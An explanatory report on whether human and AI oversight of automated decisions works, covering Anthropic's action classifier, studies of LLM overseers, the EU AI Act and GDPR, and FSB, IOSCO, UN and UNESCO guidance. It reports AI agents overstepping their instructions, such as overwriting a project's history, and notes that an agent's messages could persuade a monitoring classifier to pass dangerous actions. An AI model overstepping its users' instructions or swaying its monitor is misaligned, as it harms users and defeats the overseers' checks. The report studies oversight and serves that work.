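Anthropic's classifier reviews most actions in place of a person. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

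The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Designers also have to decide what an AI reviewer should see. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record its classifier reviews, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is fine. When the company left in the messages and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.

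*Beyond Accuracy* tested how an account of the steps behind an answer (a "procedural trace") affects the overseer. The overseers were five language models, not people. They judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with criteria such as budget and good service, and the study analysed 4,551 judgements. Each wrong recommendation violated exactly one criterion, and the overseers were always shown a customer review that revealed the problem. The study compared no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace, and a detailed trace that included a claim to have rechecked the criterion that a wrong recommendation violated.

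Even with that false claim, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But when the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, the models rejected 39% of sound recommendations when given no trace and 60% when given a detailed one. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion shifted towards rejection. Naming the restaurant in each review cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. Three of the models still rejected more sound work as the traces became more detailed, while the rejection rates of the two Anthropic models changed little.

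False alarms on this scale would defeat the purpose of an AI reviewer. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a detailed trace would help the reviewer catch less than one more error, but it would also send about 200 more sound recommendations back for people to check. The office couldn't always use confidence to filter out these false alarms, because the model that rejected the most sound work was almost exactly as confident in those rejections as in its correct acceptances.

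The study can't show whether a trace would help to hide a harder-to-see error, or how people respond to traces. In several experiments with people, explanations made wrong answers more convincing, which is nearly the opposite problem. An office that shows traces to its caseworkers would have to test the traces on caseworkers.

### When people and machines miss the same errors

Combining a person with an AI reviewer helps only if each catches errors that the other misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught just 6 of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

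Reviewers are likely to share blind spots when they see the same incomplete evidence. If the evidence doesn't show that a command affects a shared database, a person and a classifier will both rate the command safe. A person can also inherit the machine's blind spots. If the caseworker reads only the actions that an AI reviewer flags, she never sees the ones it missed. Even with the full record, she may check less carefully because she knows that a machine has already checked it.

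An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially when both use similar models. If the agent misreads an ambiguous rule on seasonal income, a reviewer with similar training could easily make the same mistake.

A person is most useful when she has information the machine lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knew what she meant and could have corrected the mistake at once. Anthropic's paid testers lacked such knowledge because they weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how much a real user would add.

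The benefits office can measure the overlap by giving its caseworkers and its AI reviewer the same records seeded with errors, having them check separately, and counting the errors both miss. If they mostly miss the same ones, caseworkers would do better to ring claimants than to reread records the AI has already checked.

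## Meeting the European Union's requirements

A benefits office in the European Union also has to show that its oversight is lawful. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. An office can follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR, because a trained caseworker with full authority may still leave the decision to the software.

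### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds the provider, here the company that develops and sells the benefits software. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the official text, which has five paragraphs.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including through suitable interface tools. A provider would find it hard to defend a screen that shows a refusal but no payslips.

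Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Confirming refusals without reading the file is arguably a foreseeable misuse, since many experiments have found people doing something similar.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could build in a stop button and specify how much time a reviewer needs per claim.

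Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the benefits office.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the office needs from its supplier | What the office has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for each type of claim | Teach caseworkers the weak spots and have an analyst watch for patterns |
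| (b) Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | A screen that makes checking easy, and a way to test reviewers | Allow enough time per claim and run the tests |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | An explanation of what "98% certain" means | Check on real files that caseworkers understand it |
| (d) Decide not to use it in a given case, or override its output | A "Reject" button that changes the payment | Permit overrides and don't punish them |
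| (e) Intervene, or halt it in a safe state | A control that holds refusals while payments continue | Give a duty officer the authority to use it |

Assessors can override Australia's aged care tool only in a few predefined circumstances, so it would probably fail point (d) if EU law applied to it.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for a known face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match can do a lot of harm in those areas. The rule doesn't apply to benefit recommendations.

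### The office's own duties

Article 26 covers the deployer. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, its second paragraph requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. They argue that what counts as necessary depends on Article 14.

If the supplier states in its instructions that a proper review takes 4 minutes, and the office gives its caseworkers 1.9 minutes, the office could hardly claim to have given them the necessary support. If the instructions don't mention time, the supplier may have neglected its own duty to identify oversight measures. The office should therefore ask about review time before it signs the contract. An office that has its own software developed and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

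### Which systems, and from when

The Act treats software as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Such software remains high-risk even if a caseworker confirms every recommendation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for.

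The European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. They run to 167 pages but cover only whether a system is high-risk, as another law firm, Hogan Lovells, points out. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. It also stresses that the classification guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

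Laux and Ruschemeier worry about a loophole in the classification. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, and no authority reviews the declaration before the system goes on sale. One ground for declaring this is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system meant only to support a decision may still sway the person making it. This exception shouldn't cover the benefits software, which makes its recommendation before the caseworker has assessed anything. A provider could more plausibly claim it for a tool that looks for inconsistencies in finished decisions.

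The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The duties haven't changed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay allows time to put the necessary standards and support in place.

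Systems in service before these dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. But Mondaq says it is unclear whether the postponement applies to public authorities. A benefits office, as a public authority, shouldn't assume that its existing software is exempt and would be wise to treat 2 December 2027 as the latest date for compliance.

### When a decision counts as automated

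Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of benefits. Exceptions exist, for example where national law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. An office not covered by an exception has to make sure that its caseworkers really make the decisions.

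The Court of Justice considered how much a person has to contribute in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores lenders use when deciding on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the judgment, a final decision can count as automated if it was decisively based on an automated one, even when the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an office can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that the GDPR treats as automated. The office itself would normally be responsible for this, because data protection law holds the deployer responsible for how it uses personal data.

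The judgment doesn't set a rate of agreement with the software above which a caseworker's involvement is too slight. Laux and Ruschemeier say that the required level of involvement remains unclear and that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a human made a decision. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that a caseworker deferred to the software. The case against the office would be strongest if the caseworker had only the software's score to go on.

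The office can collect better evidence by having caseworkers record a judgement on some claims before they see the software's recommendation. The caseworker in the earlier example switched to the software's answer in 42 of 60 disagreements, so the software seems to have been decisive in those 42. But 30 of the switches were correct. Following a more accurate system can reduce errors but also make the decisions more likely to count as automated. The office could reduce this tension by showing her the payslip behind the recommendation, so that she changes her mind because of the evidence rather than the score.

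The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a tool called HART from 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS wants deployers to presume that a system is operating autonomously when people rely this heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as advice on good practice, not as legal interpretation, but following it would also be a cautious way to prepare for a dispute under Article 22.

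### Who has to prevent automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias but doesn't specify who must prevent it.

The research they review traces the bias partly to the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls. Other causes include tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider can't do much about those, but the office can. But Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, so a provider might put a warning in the manual and consider its duty done, while the office points out that the duty belongs to the provider.

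Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that a measure that doesn't achieve its aim can't be enough. They also think the office shares the duty to address the causes it controls, because caseworkers need the "necessary" training and support. They call this interpretation plausible, which is fair, but an office could object that the legislators named automation bias in only one of the two articles.

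The Act doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting sound output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this omission gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage too many rejections. The deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences. Reviewer C in the first table would look free of automation bias, but she left more wrong decisions than the software did alone.

Proving a breach would also be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, so Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could serve as evidence that the duty wasn't met. But one wrongly confirmed refusal doesn't show bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software. Re-enacting the situation as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely for now on expert witnesses, who could look at the time stamps on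 the overseers' decisions and at what the office told the overseers about automation bias.

A court would have better evidence if the office had already tested its reviewers. Suppose the software recommends refusal in 50 test files that should all lead to a grant. Caseworkers who decide these claims without seeing the recommendation get 35 right, while similar caseworkers who see it get 20 right. The difference is too large to attribute to chance and suggests that the recommendations mislead caseworkers. The test would show that the arrangement is prone to automation bias, but not that the bias caused a particular claimant's refusal.

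Laux and Ruschemeier propose that official standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. A standard could also include a checklist of causes of the bias and remedies for it that psychologists have verified. This would at least prevent providers from complying with only a warning in the manual. It wouldn't settle how the provider and the office should divide the work, but they could agree on that in their contract.

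### Two kinds of guidance

The EDPS briefing identifies twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case. The questions in the last column apply them to the benefits office.

| Mistaken assumption | Case described by the EDPS | Question for the office |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | Which kinds of claim did the supplier never test? |
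| It will hand over unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks | Does a claim with conflicting income records reach a person? |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists misread mammograms after wrong suggestions | How would caseworkers decide without the software? |
| With a human supervisor, the decision isn't automated | Police in Durham often followed HART | Who or what decides when the two disagree? |
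| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisers couldn't change how it applied its grading algorithm | What happens to staff who override? |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down | Do reviewers outperform the software alone? |
| Overseers have suitable means of overriding | Polish client advisors could override on paper but not in practice | Does an override change the payment? |
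| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of antidepressant | Do explanations raise the hit rate? |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge it | Would the software be acceptable if reviewers missed half its errors? |
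| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in reading a risk score | Do written rules say when to override? |
| They are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | How long can caseworkers stay attentive? |
| They have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked to volume targets | What do the office's targets reward? |

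The EDPS mostly chose cases in which something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often each assumption is false. They are still useful for finding weak points before the software goes live.

The guideline from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), is more procedural. It goes through Article 14 point by point and sets out who should do what and which documents to keep. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and it isn't binding. One of its two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid to families, which is very close to the benefits office.

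For that system, AESIA recommends that a public official validate every proposed amount using the family's economic and social information. It considers this kind of human-in-the-loop arrangement the usual choice for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases. The system should record both its proposal and the official's decision, which would give the office the data to calculate an override rate. It should also tell families in plain language why it refused their application and what would have to change for them to qualify. AESIA wants staff training to end with an assessment.

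AESIA also describes a "forced error" mode, which inserts deliberate errors to test staff. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the correct range. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA sensibly allows it only in test environments, because it could cause real errors in live use. However, as in any concentrated test, officials will probably catch a higher share of errors than they would in live use. An official who spots the error but miscalculates the amount could also fail, so the office should score detection and correction separately.

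The guideline ends with a list of 32 documents. The provider prepares 20, the deployer prepares 11, and both contribute to one on biometric identification. Eight of the deployer's documents set out what the software must support on matters such as data, records and cybersecurity, and only three concern how the office runs its oversight. None of the 32 documents records how many errors staff caught, so an office could complete the whole list without knowing what share of errors its staff catch.

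AESIA and the EDPS disagree most clearly about transparency. AESIA calls it essential for oversight because people have to understand a system to monitor it. The EDPS warns that explanations can give people false confidence, particularly in unusual cases. A caseworker needs to know why the software refused a claim, but the experiments on screen design support the EDPS's caution.

AESIA and the EDPS also differ on responsibility. AESIA wants the people who use a system to know that they have final responsibility for the decision. The EDPS explicitly avoids making individual operators solely responsible for the conditions of good oversight, and asks organisations to provide stable jobs, fair pay and enough time for review. The office should follow the EDPS, because telling a caseworker who has 1.9 minutes per claim that she has final responsibility would worry her without helping her find errors.

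### Where the standards stand

Official standards could eventually make these duties more precise. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Each draft goes out for public comment and later to a formal vote. The comment period for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft on logging, lasted about two months. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow the standard meet the legal requirement it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

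The Commission has done this for one AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published in December. That standard covers providers' quality management under Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that they comply with Article 14.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to a listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By May 2026 that draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Oversight moved to a new Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which ISS (2026) registered in March. AESIA's December 2025 guideline still refers readers to Part 1.

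Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft of Part 3, dated September 2026, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on human oversight for any sector. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may not cover staffing and workload in enough detail for a benefits office that buys its software. Following the draft gives no presumption of conformity until it becomes a standard and the Commission publishes the reference.

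ISO/IEC 42105 is a separate international project on human oversight. Langer and colleagues listed it as a committee draft in 2025, a stage at which its text can still change considerably. Even a finished international standard gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes its reference.

It matters who writes the standards, because the standards may settle in practice what counts as effective oversight. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up transparency with the Commission in November.

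### Complying without a pass mark

None of the laws or guidance described here sets a numerical test of whether oversight works. Article 14 requires two people to verify biometric matches, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a minimum hit rate or review time. The test in SCHUFA was whether the automated result was decisive, and the EDPS and AESIA don't set a numerical threshold either. The published scope of prEN 18229-3 mentions requirements and guidance but no thresholds.

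The benefits office therefore has to choose its own thresholds. For example, it could require its reviewers to catch at least 60% of seeded wrongful refusals and to reject no more than 5% of sound recommendations. Meeting these thresholds wouldn't prove compliance, but it would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate. The office should also justify its choice, since a 60% threshold still allows reviewers to miss up to four in ten of the seeded wrongful refusals.

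The office can start before December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the office should first check whether national law authorises automated decisions. If it does not, the office should collect evidence that its caseworkers actually make the decisions. Its next software contract should require error rates for each type of claim, a test mode and a way to hold refusals. It should then test its reviewers early enough that, if they fail, it can still change the screen or hire more staff.

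The office should also keep the results of failed tests. An expert witness examining a wrongful refusal in 2029 could use them to establish when the office learned of a weakness and how it responded.

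## Guidance from governments, financial supervisors and UN bodies

The EU's rules are binding but set no threshold for adequate oversight. Most guidance from other bodies isn't binding, but some of it gives more detail on how to run oversight. A benefits office can use even guidance written for banks, because a bank that uses software to help decide which loans to refuse faces a similar oversight problem.

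### Who writes the guidance and whom it binds

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and covers any organisation that uses AI agents. The agency plans to revise it and has asked companies for feedback and case studies.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In June it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a "menu" of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. According to the FSB (2026) announcement, Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the AI workstream. The draft drew on input from financial firms and their technology vendors. The FSB strongly encouraged boards to refer to the practices but said they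 were not an international standard.

The consultation was open to anyone for six weeks. The responses published by the FSB (2026) include several from banking associations. GFMA (2026), the response of a trade body for global financial firms, asked the FSB to keep the text principles-based and not to turn its practices or case studies into prescriptive rules. So the firms that would apply the practices had several chances to shape them. This probably made the practices more workable, but banks have little reason to ask for tests they might fail. None of the seven consultation questions was about how a firm could find out whether its overseers catch errors.

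The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, wrote its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* for supervisors rather than firms. The toolkit, published on 25 May 2026, is non-binding and non-prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). It may still affect firms, because supervisors can ask its questions during inspections. IOSCO is now reviewing firms' governance, disclosure and recordkeeping practices, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

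In the UK, a decision is solely automated under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has serious effects, the organisation must give the person safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains in its guidance what counts as meaningful involvement. The guidance isn't law, but an organisation that ignored it would have trouble defending its practice to the ICO.

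### The same term for different arrangements

IOSCO's toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Three are human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. In the fourth, "human in control", the software can only make recommendations, which a person is free to use or ignore.

Many accounts don't separate this level from "human in the loop", but the difference can affect how carefully she works. If her approval makes the software send the letter, agreeing takes one click. If she has to write the decision herself, agreeing and disagreeing take similar effort, so she has less reason to let a doubtful refusal through.

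Supervisors may use these levels, along with a system's complexity and the harm it could do to clients and markets, to judge how risky the system is. But the levels don't show whether someone will notice a problem and be able to fix it before it does harm, which is what supervisors want to know. A caseworker who copies every recommendation within 20 seconds is still "in control" by this definition. If a supervisor gave the system a lower risk rating because of her position, a nominal check would reduce scrutiny of the firm, which is close to the harm that Green attributes to oversight policies. IOSCO does warn that overseers may rely too much on AI, and asks whether they have the necessary capabilities and knowledge and are sufficiently accountable.

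The FSB's draft uses "human on the loop" more loosely, for a person who intervenes periodically or only when necessary. Its example is a chatbot that handles routine questions alone and alerts an employee when a customer seems frustrated. Nobody sees the routine answers before customers do, so IOSCO might class most of the chatbot's work as out of the loop. A supplier that calls the chatbot "on the loop" would be right by the FSB's definition but could mislead a buyer who uses IOSCO's. The office's contract should therefore specify who sees which outputs, and whether they see them before the outputs take effect.

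The FSB's draft also includes forms of oversight that don't fit on a scale of involvement. "Human in command" means that senior people decide how much autonomy a system gets and what its limits are. "Contestability" means that customers can appeal decisions, such as a refused loan. A "kill switch" can stop a system completely or gradually hand its work back to people.

Handing work back to people requires enough staff who can do it. If the office's software stopped and caseworkers had to decide all 1,200 daily claims at 15 minutes each, the office would need 63 caseworkers at work, compared with the 17 who review recommendations now. Without the extra staff, switching off the software would leave most claims undecided. That may still be the right choice when the software is making harmful mistakes, but the office should know the consequence beforehand.

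### When a person has to approve

Under Singapore's framework, organisations should set checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. The FSB's draft similarly suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. It also suggests approval by one or two people for financial transactions above a certain value, which it doesn't specify.

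Two approvals can work well here, provided the second person judges independently, because one objection is enough to stop the payment.

A threshold based on value would protect the benefits office's budget better than its claimants. If an agent needs approval only for payments above €2,000, it could misread a rule and make 500 wrong payments of €300, spending €150,000 without triggering a review. The office could catch this by also applying a threshold to total payments. But a wrongful refusal involves no payment, so no threshold based on value would catch it. The office needs a separate trigger for refusals.

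The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, describes how the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, citing comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the technology's distinct risks. The FSB now considers more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. Firms still decide where to put the triggers, so two banks could follow the same advice and require approval for very different actions.

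The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right. A manager who has watched a caseworker handle 200 claims well can reasonably trust her with a slightly unusual one and expect her to ask for help if she is unsure. An agent with the same record might fail on the next claim because an employer's letter has an unfamiliar layout, and might not ask for help.

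Some personnel procedures remain useful. Elsewhere, the draft recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs. But an agent can change faster than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or new prompts. An office that had already tested its reviewers would then have reason to test them again after such a change.

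IOSCO's levels describe forms of approval but not when a firm should use each. The UK rules let organisations make some decisions without approval, as long as they provide the safeguards and meet the law's other conditions. For example, a benefits office could let software decide some claims alone.

### What the texts accept as evidence

The FSB's draft gives the most detail on whether oversight works. It defines effective oversight by its tangible positive impact, much as the EDPS does, and contrasts meaningful oversight with a "tick-the-box" exercise. Under the draft, firms should assess whether their overseers are effective, record when people override the system and study the patterns. Firms that use AI agents should investigate people who approve everything without changes, and people who override the agent so often that it seems badly out of line with what those people want.

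An override pattern can justify an investigation, but it isn't enough to decide whether a reviewer is effective. In the earlier example, Reviewer B had an unremarkable override rate but caught few errors. If only 5 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an ideal reviewer with the same sensitivity as Reviewer A would override about 8 and approve more than 99%. An auditor looking for rubber-stamping would probably question this ideal reviewer and pass Reviewer B.

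The draft recommends adversarial testing of the AI, but not of the staff who oversee it. It says people should try to coerce a language model or an agent into acting outside its limits, and firms should test how agents behave with one another. A bank could extend this testing to its staff at little cost. It could make an agent request a harmful payment in a copy of the system where no money can move, show the request to the people who normally approve payments, and count how many refuse it. Anthropic did essentially this with its 1,053 testers, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

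Two of the draft's remedies for automation bias need care. One is to give staff performance metrics that reward the quality of their oversight decisions. A bank can't measure that quality without knowing the right answers, and if it uses the override rate instead, staff will override the AI just to raise that rate. The other is to have the AI show confidence scores. These could make the problem worse, because people in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI was confident.

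Other parts of the draft are easier to adopt as they stand. It recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch not be the people who designed it. This gives them some of the independence that Baum and Laux want, though both groups may still answer to the same manager. The draft also recommends that firms record who is responsible at each stage and train people for the stage they oversee. An auditor can easily confirm these preparations from documents, but they are weak evidence of how well the oversight works.

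The UK's ICO says individual reviewers must play an active rather than token role, with the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation themselves and consider all the available information. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they really assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated.

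Written reasons help, because a caseworker who writes "payslip on page 12 confirms the income" has evidently opened the file. Such records can persuade a regulator that a person took part in the decision, which is the test under UK law, but they don't show how many wrongful refusals the caseworker let through.

Singapore's framework notes that people may approve an agent's requests too readily. It calls on organisations to keep their oversight effective, but leaves the choice of measure to them. IOSCO's report contains metrics, but Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* describes them as a way to track AI adoption and use. Such figures could show a supervisor, for example, that 40 firms use AI to give investment advice, but not whether anyone at those firms corrects bad advice.

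### The UN's civilian track

Guidance from financial supervisors applies only to the firms they supervise. The UN has a forum where every member state can discuss human oversight, among other subjects.

General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 independent experts that reports to it. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, member states adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue covers civilian uses of AI, while separate UN talks deal with weapons. Its mandate, as reproduced on the UN page on the Dialogue, includes the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems in line with international law. Governments agreed to discuss robust human oversight but didn't define it or promise to require it.

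The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. One of its four themes combined human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told delegates that oversight can't be a rubber stamp, according to the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic transcript of that session and not an official record. He said an identified person must have the authority, competence, time and independence to do the job, and the power to change or even stop the system.

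Türk's list would rule out many bad arrangements, such as giving a caseworker 1.9 minutes per claim, but it omits access to evidence, which Sterz and colleagues count among the conditions for effective oversight.

He also compared AI with new medicines, which can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market and often fail because they don't work. He was arguing for regulation of AI, but the comparison applies equally well to oversight. Regulators don't approve a drug just because a qualified doctor will prescribe it, and an overseer's qualifications are similarly poor evidence that oversight prevents harm.

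Other speakers disagreed somewhat about what the difficulty is. Sima Bahous, who heads UN Women, said the principles already exist but implementation and accountability are missing. Morocco's minister delegate, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, thought existing rights and legal mechanisms are poorly suited to effects inside people's minds, such as the manipulation of children, because these effects are hard to observe or measure. Automation bias is also an effect inside someone's mind, but an office can measure its results, so Bahous's view seems more accurate here.

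After the session, the Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist and call for investment and cooperation.
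- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four points mentions human oversight, although the mandate names it and one theme was partly about it. The point on human rights comes closest. The omission doesn't mean that governments rejected oversight, since delegates can discuss a subject at length without the Co-Chairs seeing their views converge. But the four points aren't evidence of international support for a particular standard of oversight.

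Even if the summary had endorsed such a standard, the endorsement would carry limited weight. Global Partners Digital points out that governments don't negotiate the summary and that the Dialogue produces nothing binding. When governments negotiate a text, their diplomats can dispute individual words and reject sentences. A government that joins the consensus will then struggle to claim that it never accepted the wording, and others can quote the text in the next negotiation. The Co-Chairs' summary records what two ambassadors observed, so a government that dislikes a sentence in it can attribute the sentence to them.

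However, negotiation tends to weed out the most specific demands, because they are the most likely to meet objections. Every government could accept "robust human oversight" partly because the phrase commits nobody to anything specific. Türk's description would be far more useful to an office, but no government has to follow it. Organisations can propose more precise wording at the next session, in New York in May 2027, and the results will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation that year.

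### A ready-made questionnaire

The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is a ready-to-use questionnaire based on a recommendation on AI ethics that 193 member states adopted in 2021. The questionnaire is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too.

The first pages already include questions that bear on oversight. The office has to say who will use the system and how competent they are. It has to choose from a list whether users can opt out of an output, challenge or correct it, reverse it afterwards, or do none of these. It also has to justify using AI at all. A later section covers human oversight and determination. Like the sections on UNESCO's other principles, it has questions about whether the procedural safeguards are sufficient and what good or harm the system could do where the office will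 use it.

The answers describe an oversight arrangement but don't show whether it works. Poland's employment services could have ticked "Users can challenge or correct the AI system's output", although many client advisors could do so only in theory.

The questionnaire is most useful before the office signs a contract. UNESCO suggests sending parts of it to bidders, using their answers to help choose a supplier, and putting any necessary safeguards in the contract. The FSB's draft similarly advises banks to consider, before they acquire a system, how far its design allows effective oversight and how much human oversight the vendor provides when it releases updates. UNESCO expects users to adapt its questions, so the office could add one about results. For example, it could ask whether the supplier has measured what share of planted errors reviewers caught with its screen and how many sound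 recommendations they rejected, and what it found.

UNESCO wants officials to revisit the assessment regularly after launch and encourages governments to publish it. Published assessments, revised over several years, would be the best evidence of whether the questions improve oversight. The 193 states' support for the recommendation does not show whether they do, because a government can endorse principles without completing an assessment.

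### Does any text require a test?

The table compares what an office would have to do and show under each text. The FSB entries combine the detailed June draft with the changes reported in October.

| Text | Written by | Binding? | When a person must approve | Evidence that oversight works | Can the office measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
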